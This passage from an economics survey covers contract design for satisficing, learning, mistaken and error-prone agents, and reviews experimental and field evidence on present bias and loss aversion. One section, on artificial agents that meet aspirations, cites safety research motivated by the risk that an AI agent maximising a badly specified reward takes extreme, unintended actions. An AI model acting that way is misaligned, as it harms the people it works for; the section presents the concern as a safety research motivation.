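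Despite its title, *Satisficing Contracts* (Bolton and Faure-Grimaud, 2009) models two parties who optimize, but who need time to think. Each weighs the benefit of further thought against the time it takes, whereas a satisficer stops when he finds something acceptable. The parties may therefore sign a contract that leaves some future transactions open and gives one party the right to decide them later. That party can put off the thinking, which makes her less inclined to prolong the negotiations. When their interests conflict, the parties tend to settle more in advance than would be best for them jointly.

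### A larger bonus can buy less effort

An invented example shows how much this difference matters for a contract. An agent earns a bonus b if he succeeds and nothing otherwise. Shirking costs him nothing and succeeds with probability 0.2, medium effort costs 4 and succeeds with probability 0.5, and high effort costs 10 and succeeds with probability 0.9. He considers these options in that order and chooses the first with an expected payoff of at least 5.

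| Bonus | Payoff from shirking | Payoff from medium effort | Payoff from high effort | Satisficer's choice | Maximizer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.3 | High effort | High effort |
| 20 | 4 | 6 | 8 | Medium effort | High effort |
| 25 | 5 | 8.5 | 12.5 | Shirking | High effort |

As the bonus rises, easier actions become good enough, so the satisficer works less. If success is worth 40 to the principal, raising the bonus from 17 to 25 cuts her profit from 20.7 to 3. With a maximizer, her profit would fall only to 13.5.

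The incentive constraint is different for this agent. High effort must be worth at least 5 to him, and every action he considers earlier must be worth less than 5. Only bonuses from about 16.7 to just under 18 meet both conditions.

In the standard model with a risk-neutral agent, a fixed wage affects whether he takes the job but not how hard he works. Here, a fixed wage of 5 would make him shirk whatever the bonus. If the principal instead charged him 10 for the job, any bonus from 27.8 up to just under 38 would produce high effort. The smallest of these bonuses would cost her 15 on average after the fee, the same as the smallest bonus that works without a fee, but she would have far more room for error in setting the bonus.

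An agent who optimizes with thinking costs responds to the bonus in the opposite way. Suppose he knows what shirking is worth, has to spend 3 to work out the other two payoffs, and correctly guesses how much he would gain by doing so. At a bonus of 17 he would gain only 1.9, so he shirks. He would gain 4 at a bonus of 20 and 7.5 at 25, so in both cases he works out the payoffs and chooses high effort. Raising the bonus could therefore show which kind of agent the principal has.

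The example compares the agent's aspiration with the expected payoff. Simon's own procedure is stricter and requires every possible outcome of an option to be satisfactory. None of the three actions would pass that test, because each may fail and leave the agent without a bonus.

### Search order and changing aspirations

If the agent considers high effort first, he chooses it at every bonus of at least 16.7, just as a maximizer would. If he considers medium effort first and then high effort, he chooses high effort at a bonus of 17 but medium effort at bonuses of 20 and 25. A principal who could decide which action the agent considers first would therefore get more effort without paying more.

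As long as his aspiration and the order in which he considers actions stay fixed, the satisficer fits the standard model fairly well. He behaves as if he had a stable, though unusual, objective that ranks every satisfactory action above every unsatisfactory one and favors the easiest satisfactory action. But if the wording of the contract changes the order, he may choose differently among the same three actions at the same bonus, and no single ranking of those actions can explain both choices.

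The effect of a changing aspiration depends on what changes it. Suppose the agent does the job repeatedly at a bonus of 25, and his aspiration rises by 1 each time he finds a satisfactory action. He shirks in the first round, makes a medium effort in the next three and works hard from the fifth. Once his aspiration reaches 13, no action is good enough, but if he then lowers it by 1 and searches again, he chooses high effort again. Suppose instead that his aspiration moves toward the average payoff of whatever he has been doing. Shirking is worth exactly 5, so his aspiration stays at 5 and he shirks forever.

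Artinger and colleagues describe a theory of the firm in which aspirations also depend on how well other firms have done. An agent who compared himself with others might raise his aspiration if he saw that hard-working colleagues averaged 12.5.

When the bonus is below about 16.7, none of the three payoffs reaches the original aspiration of 5, so the model needs another rule for what the agent does. At a bonus of 16, the payoffs are 3.2, 4 and 4.4, and the outcome depends entirely on that rule.

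| What the agent does if nothing is good enough | Result at a bonus of 16 |
|---|---|
| Walks away | Refuses the job |
| Takes the best action he has found | High effort |
| Lowers his aspiration by 0.7 and searches again | High effort |
| Lowers it by 1 and searches again | Medium effort |
| Lowers it by 2 and searches again | Shirking |

The principal needs to know the agent's aspiration, the order in which he considers his options, how his aspiration changes and what he does when no option meets it. With a present-biased or loss-averse agent, she often needs only one or two parameters.

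### Few models of contracts with satisficers

Very few formal models deal with contracts for satisficing agents, who stop at an option that is good enough. *The principal-agent problem with a satisficing agent* (Haller, 1985) does so directly, but the economics index EconPapers lists only seven works that cite it. One likely reason is that economists haven't agreed on what to model. *Satisficing* (Bendor, Kumar and Siegel, 2011) notes that satisficing still lacks a standard formal version. In that paper's model, satisficing leads to optimal behavior in the long run for one class of problems, but only to sensible behavior for the rest. *Investments and Asset Pricing in a World of Satisficing Agents* (Berrada, Bossaerts and Ugazio, 2024) develops a formal theory of satisficing investors, but it concerns financial markets rather than contracts.

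The closest related model may be in Papi's (2013) *Satisficing and Maximizing Consumers in a Monopolistic Screening Model*, which studies a monopolist who can't tell whether a customer maximizes or satisfices. The satisficer has a maximum price and a minimum quality, and buys nothing if no product meets both. If one satisfactory product is both cheaper and of higher quality than the others, he chooses it.

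Suppose quality q costs the seller 0.1q, and a maximizer values a product of quality q and price p at ln(q + 1) − p. If his alternative is worth about 0.3, the most profitable product to sell him has quality 9 and price 2, for a profit of 1.1. A satisficer accepts any quality of at least 4 and any price up to 2.2, so the seller would like to sell him quality 4 at price 2.2 and earn 1.8. But the satisficer would choose the maximizer's product if he saw it, because it is better and cheaper.

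The seller can solve this by raising both the price and the quality of the first product. At a quality of about 11.2 and a price just above 2.2, it is worth as much to the maximizer as before, but the satisficer rejects it because it is over his price limit. Her profit on each maximizer falls only from 1.1 to about 1.08. With these numbers, she does this unless more than 97% of her customers are maximizers. The satisficer then gets no more than his minimum. Papi assumes that she knows the satisficer's aspirations. If she set the quality slightly below his minimum, he would buy nothing.

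### Managing by target

A principal can also give the agent an aspiration by setting him a target. In *Utility*, Abbas and Matheson ask which target would lead a manager to make the same choices the principal would. They assume that the manager wants to maximize his chance of reaching the target, and that he and the principal agree on the odds.

A badly chosen target can make the manager take the wrong project. Suppose a risky project is equally likely to earn any amount from 0 to 100, and a safer one any amount from 40 to 60. The principal is risk-averse, and her utility from a result x is √x/10. She prefers the safer project, which gives her an expected utility of 0.71, compared with 0.67 for the risky one. But with a target of 70, the manager chooses the risky project, because the safer one can't reach the target.

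Abbas and Matheson solve this by giving each project its own target, called the aspiration equivalent. The target is set so that the project's probability of exceeding it equals the principal's expected utility from the project. In this example, the targets are 33.3 for the risky project and 45.9 for the safer one. The manager has a 67% chance of beating the target with the risky project and a 71% chance with the safer one, so he chooses the safer one.

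Targets therefore have to change as the agent's options change. In one example, a manager with a target of $3 million finds a project that is almost certain to beat it. The principal's attitude to risk implies a new target of $4.1 million, which the manager still has a 95% chance of beating.

This manager compares all the projects to find the best chance of meeting his target, so he is not satisficing. A satisficer content with a 65% chance would take the risky project if he came across it first.

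Wall (2021), in *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing*, simulates managers who satisfice. They examine options in sequence, and adjust both their aspirations and the number of options they are willing to examine. Wall compares them with managers who accept a change only if it improves performance, a common rule in such simulations. The results can be very different. When managers' decisions depend more on one another, the satisficers search intensively, which may destabilize the firm. Their aspirations swing up and down and sometimes become negative, so they may accept changes that make performance worse. The aspirations of managers like these depend on the rest of the organization as well as on their contract with the principal.

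### Artificial agents that meet aspirations

Designers can try to build the aspiration into an artificial agent. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for this. The researchers worry that an agent that maximizes a badly specified reward may take extreme actions nobody intended. Their agent gets a set of acceptable average results instead of a reward to maximize. For example, an instruction to buy ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each becomes a condition on the expected number of each fruit and on the expected total cost.

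The algorithm first works backward from the end of the task to estimate which average results are achievable from each situation. The agent then chooses an action, at random if necessary, and gets a new aspiration for the rest of the task. Suppose it has to collect 5 units on average, and it can collect between 0 and 4 by going left or between 6 and 10 by going right. It can choose each direction half the time and then aim for 4 on the left and 6 on the right. Aiming for 2 and 8 would also average 5. A maximizer would always go right and collect 10, but this agent has many acceptable policies, and its designers can choose among them using safety criteria.

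Dima and colleagues compare their method with three others that also avoid plain maximization. A quantilizer ranks the actions in some base distribution by expected return and picks one at random from a chosen top percentage. A decision transformer aims for a specified return rather than the highest one. An active inference agent tries to make its observations match a particular probability distribution.

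Unlike Simon's procedure, which stops at the first acceptable option, the new algorithm plans ahead and requires a model of the environment, including the probability of each result. Its guarantee covers only averages. An agent told to buy ten apples could buy none half the time and twenty the other half and still satisfy the instruction, so designers who want ten each time have to rely on the safety criteria or specify the task differently. The guarantee does not extend to networks trained in other ways.

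## Theory: agents who learn, misjudge or choose with error

A satisficing agent must know what an action would pay him before he can judge it good enough. Many agents learn this only by trying the job. Others misjudge how their work produces results, or make mistakes in choosing. Contract theories exist for all of these agents, and even for an agent whose choices fit no utility function. These theories assume less about the agent's reasoning than models of present bias or loss aversion do, but each still assumes that something about him stays the same.

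### Agents who learn from experience

Computer scientists often judge a learning agent by his regret. This is the total payoff he would have had from the best single action, taken in every round, minus the total he actually had. If action a pays u_t(a) in round t and he takes a_t, his regret after T rounds is

(max over a of Σ u_t(a)) − Σ u_t(a_t)

A learning rule is no-regret if its regret per round shrinks to zero over time, whatever the payoffs. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes this condition as, in a sense, a lower bound on rationality, since an agent who always gives the best response also meets it.

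The agent needs no beliefs or forecasts to meet this standard. He can score each action by the total it would have paid him so far, and mostly choose actions with scores at or near the top. Rules under which he rarely takes an action with a score far below the highest are called mean-based. In one of the best known, exponential weights, the probability of each action is proportional to (1 + ε) raised to the power of its score, where ε sets how fast he reacts. Some randomness is essential, because an opponent who could predict every choice could make sure that it paid nothing.

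If the principal offers the same contract in every round, the learner settles on his best response, and she earns about as much as she would from a standard agent. Lin and Chen (2024) show in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* that her shortfall is at most proportional to the square root of his regret per round. The square root appears because an action that is slightly worse for him can be much worse for her. An agent whose regret averages 0.01 may, in one round out of ten, take an action that is 0.1 worse for him, and each of those rounds can reduce her payoff by far more than 0.1. She needs to know a limit on his regret to get this guarantee, but she doesn't need to know his learning rule.

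### How a changing contract exploits a learner

The principal can sometimes earn more by changing the contract. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three actions. The version below multiplies the paper's payoffs by six, so that success is worth 6 to the principal.

| Action | Cost to the agent | Chance of success | Expected value to the principal |
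|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate effort | 1 | 1/2 | 3 |
| High effort | 3 | 1 | 6 |

With a fixed contract, she can pay 2 for each success and get moderate effort, or pay 4 and get high effort. Either way she keeps 2 a round, or 200 over 100 rounds.

Suppose she instead pays slightly more than 4 for the first 50 rounds and nothing after that. In the first half, high effort earns a mean-based learner 4 − 3 = 1 a round. Moderate effort would also have earned him 2 − 1 = 1, but the slight excess over 4 makes him choose high effort. When the pay stops, the score of high effort falls by 3 a round and that of moderate effort by only 1, so he switches to moderate effort. He keeps working because moderate effort still has a score of 50 from the first half, while doing nothing has a score of 0. It takes another 50 rounds of unpaid work for the score of moderate effort to fall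 to 0.

| After round | Score of high effort | Score of moderate effort | Score of no effort | What he does next | Principal's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | High effort | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | Moderate effort | 100 |
| 75 | −25 | 25 | 0 | Moderate effort | 175 |
| 100 | −100 | 0 | 0 | No effort | 250 |

The principal makes 250 instead of 200. The agent gains 50 in the first half and loses it in the second, for a total of 0. Yet his regret is zero, because none of the three actions would have earned him more than 0 if he had taken it throughout.

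The scheme works because a mean-based learner responds to the average of all contracts so far, not to the current one. The average payment promised for a success falls gradually from 4 to 2, the lowest rate at which moderate effort is worthwhile. Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract. They prove that if payment is always a share of the value the agent produces, no schedule beats the best free-fall contract, which pays a constant share for a while and then nothing.

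In some settings, free fall leaves both the principal and the agent better off than the best fixed contract, because the generous early pay gets the agent to do valuable work that the fixed contract would not have paid for. With more complicated contracts, free fall may not be the best schedule. In one case with four actions, the best free-fall contract earns the principal at most 0.753 a round, while another schedule earns at least 0.764. Guruganesh and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can find the best schedule in general.

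### When a fixed contract is best

The principal's gain in the example depends on the agent having a moderate action to fall back on. If he could choose only between high effort and none, he would work only while the average promise was at least 3. She would then keep at most 3 a round however she timed the payments, and she could earn that by paying 3 every round.

She also needs to know when the relationship will end. If she stops paying after round 50, she does better than with the fixed contract only if the relationship ends between rounds 50 and 125. After round 100 the agent does nothing and her total stays at 250, while the fixed contract would keep earning her 2 a round. She could start paying again, but she would first have to rebuild the average. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that, for any given percentage, no schedule can guarantee beating the best fixed contract by that percentage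 if the range of possible end dates is wide enough.

A better learning rule also protects the agent. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) defines swap regret, which compares what the agent did with every fixed way of replacing his actions with others. In the example, making no effort whenever he made a moderate effort would have saved him 50, so his swap regret is 50 although his ordinary regret is 0.

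As Hartline explains, a learner with low swap regret keeps a separate record for the rounds in which he took each action. When this agent switches to moderate effort, he starts a new record, in which moderate effort loses 1 a round and doing nothing loses 0. He soon stops working, so the principal gets very little unpaid work. Lin and Chen prove that, against such a learner, the principal's average profit can exceed the profit from her best fixed strategy by at most an amount proportional to his swap regret per round. This limit holds even if she knows his learning rule, but not if he has private information, such as what an item in an auction is worth to him.

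The free-fall contract works against every mean-based rule, so the principal does not have to know which one the agent uses. Taking as much as possible from a particular learner is harder. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) finds that in zero-sum games, the stronger player can collect the learner's maximal regret only by exploiting the learner's specific update rule.

### What a learner's choices reveal

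The learner's scores make sense only if the payoffs behind them are stable. Someone who finds the same effort unpleasant one day and pleasant the next cannot learn much from the average. Hartline describes a method by Nekipelov and colleagues (2015) that can check for this stability by looking for a fixed value and a level of regret that together explain an agent's bids in repeated auctions.

Suppose a bidder bought 40 identical items over 100 rounds for a total of 160. A lower bid would have won 20 items for 20, and a higher one 60 items for 280. For him to have no regret, an item would have to be worth at least 7 to him, because he paid 140 more than the lower bid would have cost and got 20 more items. It would also have to be worth at most 6, because the higher bid would have won another 20 items for an extra 120. No fixed value meets both conditions. The closest is 6.5, at which either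 alternative bid would have earned him 10 more, a regret of 0.1 a round. A regret this small fits a learner with a stable value. If the smallest possible regret stayed large after many rounds, either he would not be learning well or his value would be changing.

Hartline reports that refinements of this method predicted behavior better than classical models did in several human experiments and in online advertising auctions. These predictions apply to agents who react to a record of past payoffs. A language model with fixed weights has such a record only if its input contains one.

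Limited memory can also keep a principal and an agent from reaching the theoretically optimal contract. Reinwald, Leitner and Wall (2021), in *Limited intelligence and performance-based compensation*, simulated both with limited access to information and limited memory of it, and they did not reach the optimal sharing rule. The limits hurt the agent much more than the principal, who withheld part of his pay to protect her own payoff. However, both the principal and the agent kept the same utility function throughout.

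### Agents with a wrong model of the task

An experienced agent may know exactly what usually happens when he works and still be wrong about what would happen if he didn't. In *Equilibrium contracts and boundedly rational expectations*, Schumacher and Thysen (2022) give the example of a marketer who calls potential customers without their consent. The calls raise sales by informing customers and lower them by damaging the firm's reputation, but the marketer considers only the first effect.

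Suppose calling raises the chance that customers are well informed from 30% to 70%, and cuts the chance of a good reputation from 60% to 20%. The chance of high sales starts at 10%, and rises by 50 percentage points if customers are well informed and by 25 if the reputation is good. Calling then raises the chance of high sales from 40% to 50%.

The marketer always calls, so all his data come from a firm whose reputation is usually bad. He sees high sales 65% of the time when customers are informed and 15% of the time when they are not. From this he correctly infers that his chance of high sales is 0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 15% = 50%. He also infers that without the calls it would be 0.3 × 65% + 0.7 × 15% = 30%, but he overlooks that the firm's reputation would recover, which would make it 40%.

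He therefore believes that calling adds 20 points when it adds only 10. If calling costs him 1 and his pay cannot be negative, a bonus of 5 for high sales will get him to call, whereas a marketer who understood the task would need 10. So his expected pay is 2.5 instead of 5. But he correctly expects 2.5 when he takes the job, so he is not exploited in the way a naive borrower is.

This result requires the agent's model to be "perfect", which means that whenever two variables in it both affect a third, it also allows for a link between those two. His forecast of average results is then correct, so the participation constraint is the same as usual and only the incentive constraint can change. That change may also hurt the principal. If calling improved the firm's reputation, the marketer would underestimate the benefit of calling and need a larger bonus.

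His experience gives him no reason to doubt his model as long as he always calls. If he sometimes skipped the call, he could compare sales with and without calls and discover the true effect of calling. But he might not bother, since his model implies that he can work out the answer without the comparison.

An agent who misjudges the consequences of his actions is easier to exploit. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch*, Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026) study a task in which each action moves the agent from one state to another with some probability. The principal knows the true probabilities, while the agent chooses the actions that are best under his own mistaken ones. She can then promise large payments for events he thinks are more likely than they are. If an event has a 10% chance and he believes it has a 50% chance, he expects to receive 5 on average from a promised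 payment of 10, while she expects to pay 1.

In simulations by Yılmaz and colleagues, averaged over 20 random examples, the principal promised more than she would have promised an agent with correct beliefs, but she paid less and earned more. The agent received less than he expected. Yılmaz and colleagues also let the principal learn the agent's model by watching his choices. She starts with a finite list of candidate models and must know what each action costs him. His model does not change while she learns.

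### Agents who choose with error

In quantal response, the agent does not always take the best action, but he takes better actions more often. Lin and Chen credit this model to McKelvey and Palfrey (1995). If action a has a payoff of v(a), the agent chooses it with probability

exp(ρv(a)) / Σ exp(ρv(a′))

where the sum covers all his actions and ρ measures his precision. At ρ = 0 he chooses at random, and as ρ grows he comes closer to always choosing the best action.

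In the opening example, with a bonus for the result worth 7, high and moderate effort tie at the minimum bonus of 3. An agent with ρ = 20 then chooses each about half the time, and the principal earns 3 instead of 3.5. If she raises the bonus to 3.3, he makes fewer mistakes, choosing high effort 88% of the time, and her profit rises to 3.14.

If the payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Lin and Chen show that the agent's errors lower his payoff by at most [1 + ln(nρ)]/ρ on average, where n is the number of actions. With three actions and ρ = 100, this bound is 0.067. Their results for agents who come close to the best response therefore also apply to him.

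Quantal response makes random behavior predictable, but it assumes a stable payoff for each action and a stable ρ. It also implies that the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their payoffs, so adding a third action should leave those odds unchanged. A laboratory experiment can test this.

### Choices without a utility function

In *Behavioral Implementation*, de Clippel (2014) drops the assumption that agents have payoffs. He describes each agent by a choice function, which specifies what the agent chooses from every possible menu. These choices need not come from any ranking of the options.

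De Clippel studies rules for groups, in which the others' actions leave each person with a menu of possible outcomes. The group is in equilibrium if everyone's choice from his own menu is the outcome that occurs. Suppose the designer wants outcome x in some circumstances but not in others. She needs a menu for each person from which he chooses x whenever she wants it. When she doesn't want it, at least one person must choose something else from his same menu. De Clippel shows that this condition is necessary and that, with at least three people, a somewhat stronger version is sufficient.

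The principle is easier to see with one agent. The tempted agent with a rising cost of self-control chose full work over light work, but switched to light work when he could also shirk. A principal who wants full work can leave shirking off the menu and offer just the other two options. If she wants light work while keeping full work on the menu, she has to include shirking too, although he never chooses it. Deleting options that nobody takes, as is usually done, would therefore change the result.

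The principal has to know what the agent would choose from every menu she might offer, though not why. With ten actions, there are 1,013 menus of two or more. Each new level of pay creates new options, and a choice function gives her no way to predict what he will do with them. The approach also assumes that he always makes the same choice from the same menu. If the wording also affects his choice, she needs a separate choice function for each wording.

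### Contracts that allow for unknown actions

Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, studies a principal who knows the agent's goal but only some of the actions he can take. She wants the highest profit she can guarantee whatever his other actions are. The agent is risk-neutral and his pay cannot be negative. Carroll proves that no contract gives a better guarantee than the best linear one, which pays the agent a fixed share α of the value he produces.

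In the opening example, high effort costs the agent 2 and is worth 6 to the principal. Under a linear contract it gives him 6α − 2. He will take an unknown action only if it gives him at least as much, so his expected pay from that action must be at least 6α − 2. The principal keeps (1 − α)/α for each unit she pays him. Her profit is therefore at least

(1 − α)(6α − 2)/α

This is largest when α is about 0.58, which guarantees her 1.07.

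The bonus of 3 that was optimal before guarantees the principal only 0.67. The agent might, for example, have a costless action that produces the result worth 7 slightly more than one time in six and nothing otherwise. He would prefer it to high effort, and she would keep 4 about one time in six. Even the best bonus for that result alone, about 4.1, guarantees only 1.00. The linear contract does better because anything that raises the agent's expected pay also raises her profit. However, if the agent has no unknown actions, she earns 2.54 from the linear contract instead of 3.5.

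This contract is robust to uncertainty about what the agent can do, but not about what he wants. The calculation assumes that he maximizes his expected pay minus his costs, and that he knows his own options and their odds. If he is instead a satisficer who considers doing nothing before any other option and finds it good enough, the principal makes no profit.

### What each theory needs to stay constant

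The table lists what each theory of the agent, from present bias to robust contracts, holds fixed. The observations in the last column count against a theory only if they recur when the experimenter repeats the test.

| Theory of the agent | What has to stay constant | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias | The parameter β | A β estimated from some choices fails to predict others with the same delays but different wording |
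| Loss aversion | The parameter λ and the rule that sets the reference point | Two descriptions that the rule assigns the same reference point lead to different choices |
| Several selves | The list of selves and the rule for which one acts | The same options, cues and demands on his attention bring out different selves |
| Satisficing | The rule that sets his aspiration, and the order in which he considers options | He rejects an option he used to accept, although nothing has happened that should raise his aspiration |
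| Learning | The payoff of each action under given terms | After many rounds, every fixed set of payoffs still implies a large regret |
| Wrong model of the task | His model of the task and his payoffs | His forecast for an untried action changes although he has seen no new data |
| Quantal response | The payoff of each action and the precision ρ | Adding a third action changes the odds between the other two |
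| Choice function | What he chooses from each menu | He chooses differently from the same menu when only the wording changes |
| Robust contract | The payoff he maximizes, which is expected pay minus the cost of effort | He passes up an action he knows about for one that leaves him worse off |

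## Human experiments and field data: do the bias models predict behavior under contracts?

Economists built these models to describe people, and have tested them in the laboratory and on gym members, clerks, factory workers and teachers. People often respond to contracts in the direction the models predict. It is less clear whether each person's β or λ stays the same across settings.

### Gym members who overestimate their visits

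In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier studied the records of 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. At two of the clubs, the standard choice was between a monthly fee of $70 to $85 and a ten-visit pass for $100. Members who paid more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average, so each visit cost them over $17. Eighty percent of them would have saved money by paying per visit.

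Members expected to make 9.5 visits a month but averaged 4.17. A sophisticated customer might still choose the monthly contract to get himself to the gym, but that motive can't explain the gap between expected and actual visits. The monthly contract also renewed automatically until the member canceled, and on average 2.3 full months passed between a member's last visit and his cancellation.

These forecasts are evidence against a model like Chatterjee and Garrett's, in which customers have correct beliefs, but β can't be inferred from them. Suppose a visit brings benefits worth 8 later. A naive member with β = 1/2 expects to go whenever the effort is below 8, but goes only when it is below 4. A member without present bias who expects the same effort, but always finds it 4 higher, makes the same forecast and the same visits. A penalty for staying at home would help the naive member keep to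 a plan that is good for him, but it would push the other member into visits that aren't worth the effort. DellaVigna and Malmendier acknowledge that overconfidence about future efficiency fits their data as well as naivety about self-control does.

### Workers who choose a worse contract

An agent with standard preferences would never choose a contract that sometimes pays less than another and never pays more. Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015), in *Self-Control at Work*, offered such a contract to 102 data-entry workers in Mysore, India. The normal contract paid 0.03 rupees for each accurate field, plus a small attendance fee. Workers averaged about 5,300 fields a day. Under the alternative, a worker chose a daily target and earned half the piece rate if he missed it. With a target of 5,000, he would earn 150 rupees for 5,000 fields but about 75 for 4,999.

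For eight months, the researchers randomly varied each worker's contract from day to day. On days when workers could set their own target, they set one 36% of the time. Setting a target raised their output by an estimated 6%, about as much as an 18% increase in the piece rate would have. Kaur and colleagues infer that these workers valued pay, relative to effort, at least 18% more when they chose the contract than when they did the work. In the β–δ model, the ratio of these two valuations is 1/β, so the workers' β would be at most 0.85.

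The researchers also randomly assigned workers to different weekly paydays. Output was 8% higher at the end of a worker's pay week than at the beginning. Workers whose output rose most on paydays were 14 percentage points more likely to set themselves a target, and setting one raised their output by 28%. By the same reasoning, these workers' β would be at most 0.54. The payday effect and the choice of contract are different behaviors that one bias would produce, so the link between them is good evidence for a common cause.

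The exact form of the β–δ model fits less well. It implies that output should be nearly flat until payday and then jump, but output rose through the week. Workers entered 332 more fields four days before payday than they did at least six days before it, 417 more two days before and 539 more the day before. Output dipped slightly on payday, probably because workers had to stop early to collect their money.

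A discount function that falls more gradually can explain this rise, but it also implies that workers should set higher targets the evening before work than that morning, and on average they did not. Kaur and colleagues suggest that workers waited to see how slow the computer network was or whether their bus was late before setting a target. Workers at computers less sensitive to the network did set targets more often in the evening, but the researchers looked for this explanation only after seeing the results.

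### How large present bias is

Many laboratory experiments estimate β by asking people to divide money or work between an earlier and a later date. A β below 1 means that people allocate more money, or less work, to the earlier date when it is today than when both dates are in the future. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) covers 220 estimates from 28 articles that used this method. The average β was about 0.95 overall, close to 1 for money and 0.88 to 0.91 for work.

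People need not spend money on the day they receive it, so their choices about payment dates may reveal little about when they want to enjoy it. Unpleasant work is harder to shift to another day. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, studied both kinds of choice and found very little time inconsistency over money but considerably more over work. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, ran a seven-week experiment in which 100 participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages. Participants chose 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate than when it was for any later date, which implies a β of 0.83.

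Researchers may be more likely to report estimates that show present bias. Imai and colleagues found modest signs of this, especially in studies of effort. One standard correction raised the average β for effort to 0.99, while two others put it between 0.90 and 0.93. There were only nine studies of effort, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of correction. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) examined 86 studies in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* and obtained a corrected estimate of 0.94 for money. For other rewards they estimated 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.64 to 0.86 and no sign of selective reporting. Present bias was weaker for effort than for rewards such as real consumption.

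These averages are well above the β of 1/2 in the earlier examples. The table recalculates two of those examples for different values of β: the loan for a naive borrower and the promotion that is always a year away. A sophisticated borrower gets a utility of 100 from the loan.

| Source of β | β | Naive borrower's utility from the loan | Naive worker's yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier examples | 0.50 | 0 | 8 |
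| Cheung and colleagues, rewards other than money | 0.75 | 89 | 6 |
| Augenblick and Rabin, effort | 0.83 | 96 | 4.5 |
| Imai and colleagues, effort, lower estimate | 0.88 | 98 | 3.4 |
| Cheung and colleagues, money | 0.94 | 99.6 | 1.8 |

At realistic values of β, the naive borrower in this loan model loses very little. The worker's loss shrinks more slowly as the bias weakens, because his employer gains a little every year from even a slight bias. But individuals can be far from the average, as the workers in Mysore with the largest payday effects suggest, so a principal who designs a contract for the average β will misjudge them.

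### Pay described as a loss

Two field trials tested whether people work harder to keep a bonus than to earn one. *The Behavioralist Visits the Factory* (Hossain and List, 2012) varied how a Chinese electronics manufacturer described the same bonus. Teams that stood to lose a provisional bonus produced about 1% more than teams that stood to gain one. In *Enhancing the Efficacy of Teacher Incentives through Loss Aversion* (2012), Fryer, Levitt, List and Sadoff gave American teachers a bonus in advance and asked them to return it if their students didn't improve enough. Math scores rose by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, while a similar bonus paid at the end of the year had a smaller, statistically insignificant effect.

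Later evidence is less favorable to loss-framed contracts. Ferraro and Tracy (2022), in *A Reassessment of the Potential for Loss-Framed Incentive Contracts to Increase Productivity*, combined the results of earlier experiments. Describing pay as a loss raised productivity by 0.33 standard deviations in the laboratory but by only 0.02 in the field. They found signs of publication bias in the laboratory results, and their own laboratory experiment produced an effect of 0.12. Most of their participants preferred the contract that described pay as a gain. The effect on productivity was detectable only among the roughly 20% who preferred the loss-framed contract.

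This is surprising if loss aversion is as strong as other experiments suggest. Brown, Imai, Vieider and Camerer (2024) combined 607 estimates in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* and found that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as equal gains, which corresponds to a λ of about 3 when η = 1.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect of wording could be. When Kaur and colleagues raised the piece rate by a third, output rose by about 11%. If workers respond to a potential loss as they would to a higher wage, a worker who saw his whole piece rate as money he could lose, and gave it twice the weight as a result, would produce about 26% more. The effect in the factory should be smaller because a bonus is only part of a worker's pay. But a 1% increase could also mean that the wording hardly changed the workers' reference point, or that they were less loss-averse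 about wages than people are about gambles. The trial measured how wording affects output, so it can't separate these explanations.

Some people will pay for a contract that threatens them with a loss. In *Bias-Self-Management and the Role of Autonomy in Motivating Contract Performance*, Tontrup and Sprigman paid participants €1 for each table of digits in which they correctly counted a given number. Some contracts set a threshold of 5, 15 or 50 tables and described any shortfall as a penalty, although the pay was still €1 per table. Participants had to give up 20 cents, 60 cents or €1 to enter one of these contracts, and some did.

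Loss aversion alone would make a contract with a penalty less attractive. Tontrup and Sprigman argue that people choose one because they expect to slack off later and want a reason not to. They measured each participant's loss aversion in a separate lottery game, and the more loss-averse participants gained more from choosing a threshold. This may help explain why Ferraro and Tracy found an effect only among people who preferred the loss contract. An employer who imposes the same wording on everyone applies it to many workers who neither want it nor respond to it.

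Expectations can also create a sense of loss when the contract's wording does not. *Contract breach with overconfident expectations* (Fischer and Grosch, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment with students in Ghana, in which sellers promised goods they would produce by doing a task. A buyer then invested in their production, but sellers could break the promise and sell elsewhere at a higher price. Sellers who had overestimated their output broke their promises more often, and the more loss-averse they were, the more often they did so.

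Fischer and Grosch also raised some sellers' expectations by showing them an irrelevant number before they made their estimates. These sellers breached more too, which suggests that mistaken expectations caused the breaches. The result supports the theory that people compare their pay with what they expected. But Kőszegi and Rabin's version assumes that people know the true odds, so a principal who relied on it would not predict that an irrelevant number could change the reference point.

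### Moral hazard in the laboratory

The standard model also predicts some behavior correctly. In Hoppe and Schmitz's *Hidden Action and Outcome Contractibility*, 754 participants negotiated contracts in a one-shot moral hazard experiment. When the principal could not observe effort, agents' effort depended heavily on whether the contract could tie pay to the outcome, as the theory predicts. In a two-period experiment, Nieken and Schmitz found that principals can gain from letting later pay depend on earlier results, even when the tasks are unrelated, as the theory also predicts.

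In *Contracting under Incomplete Information and Social Preferences*, Hoppe and Schmitz ran an experiment with 720 participants to study agents who have private information before they sign a contract. The theory correctly predicted how behavior would change as uncertainty changed, but it predicted the size of the effects less accurately.

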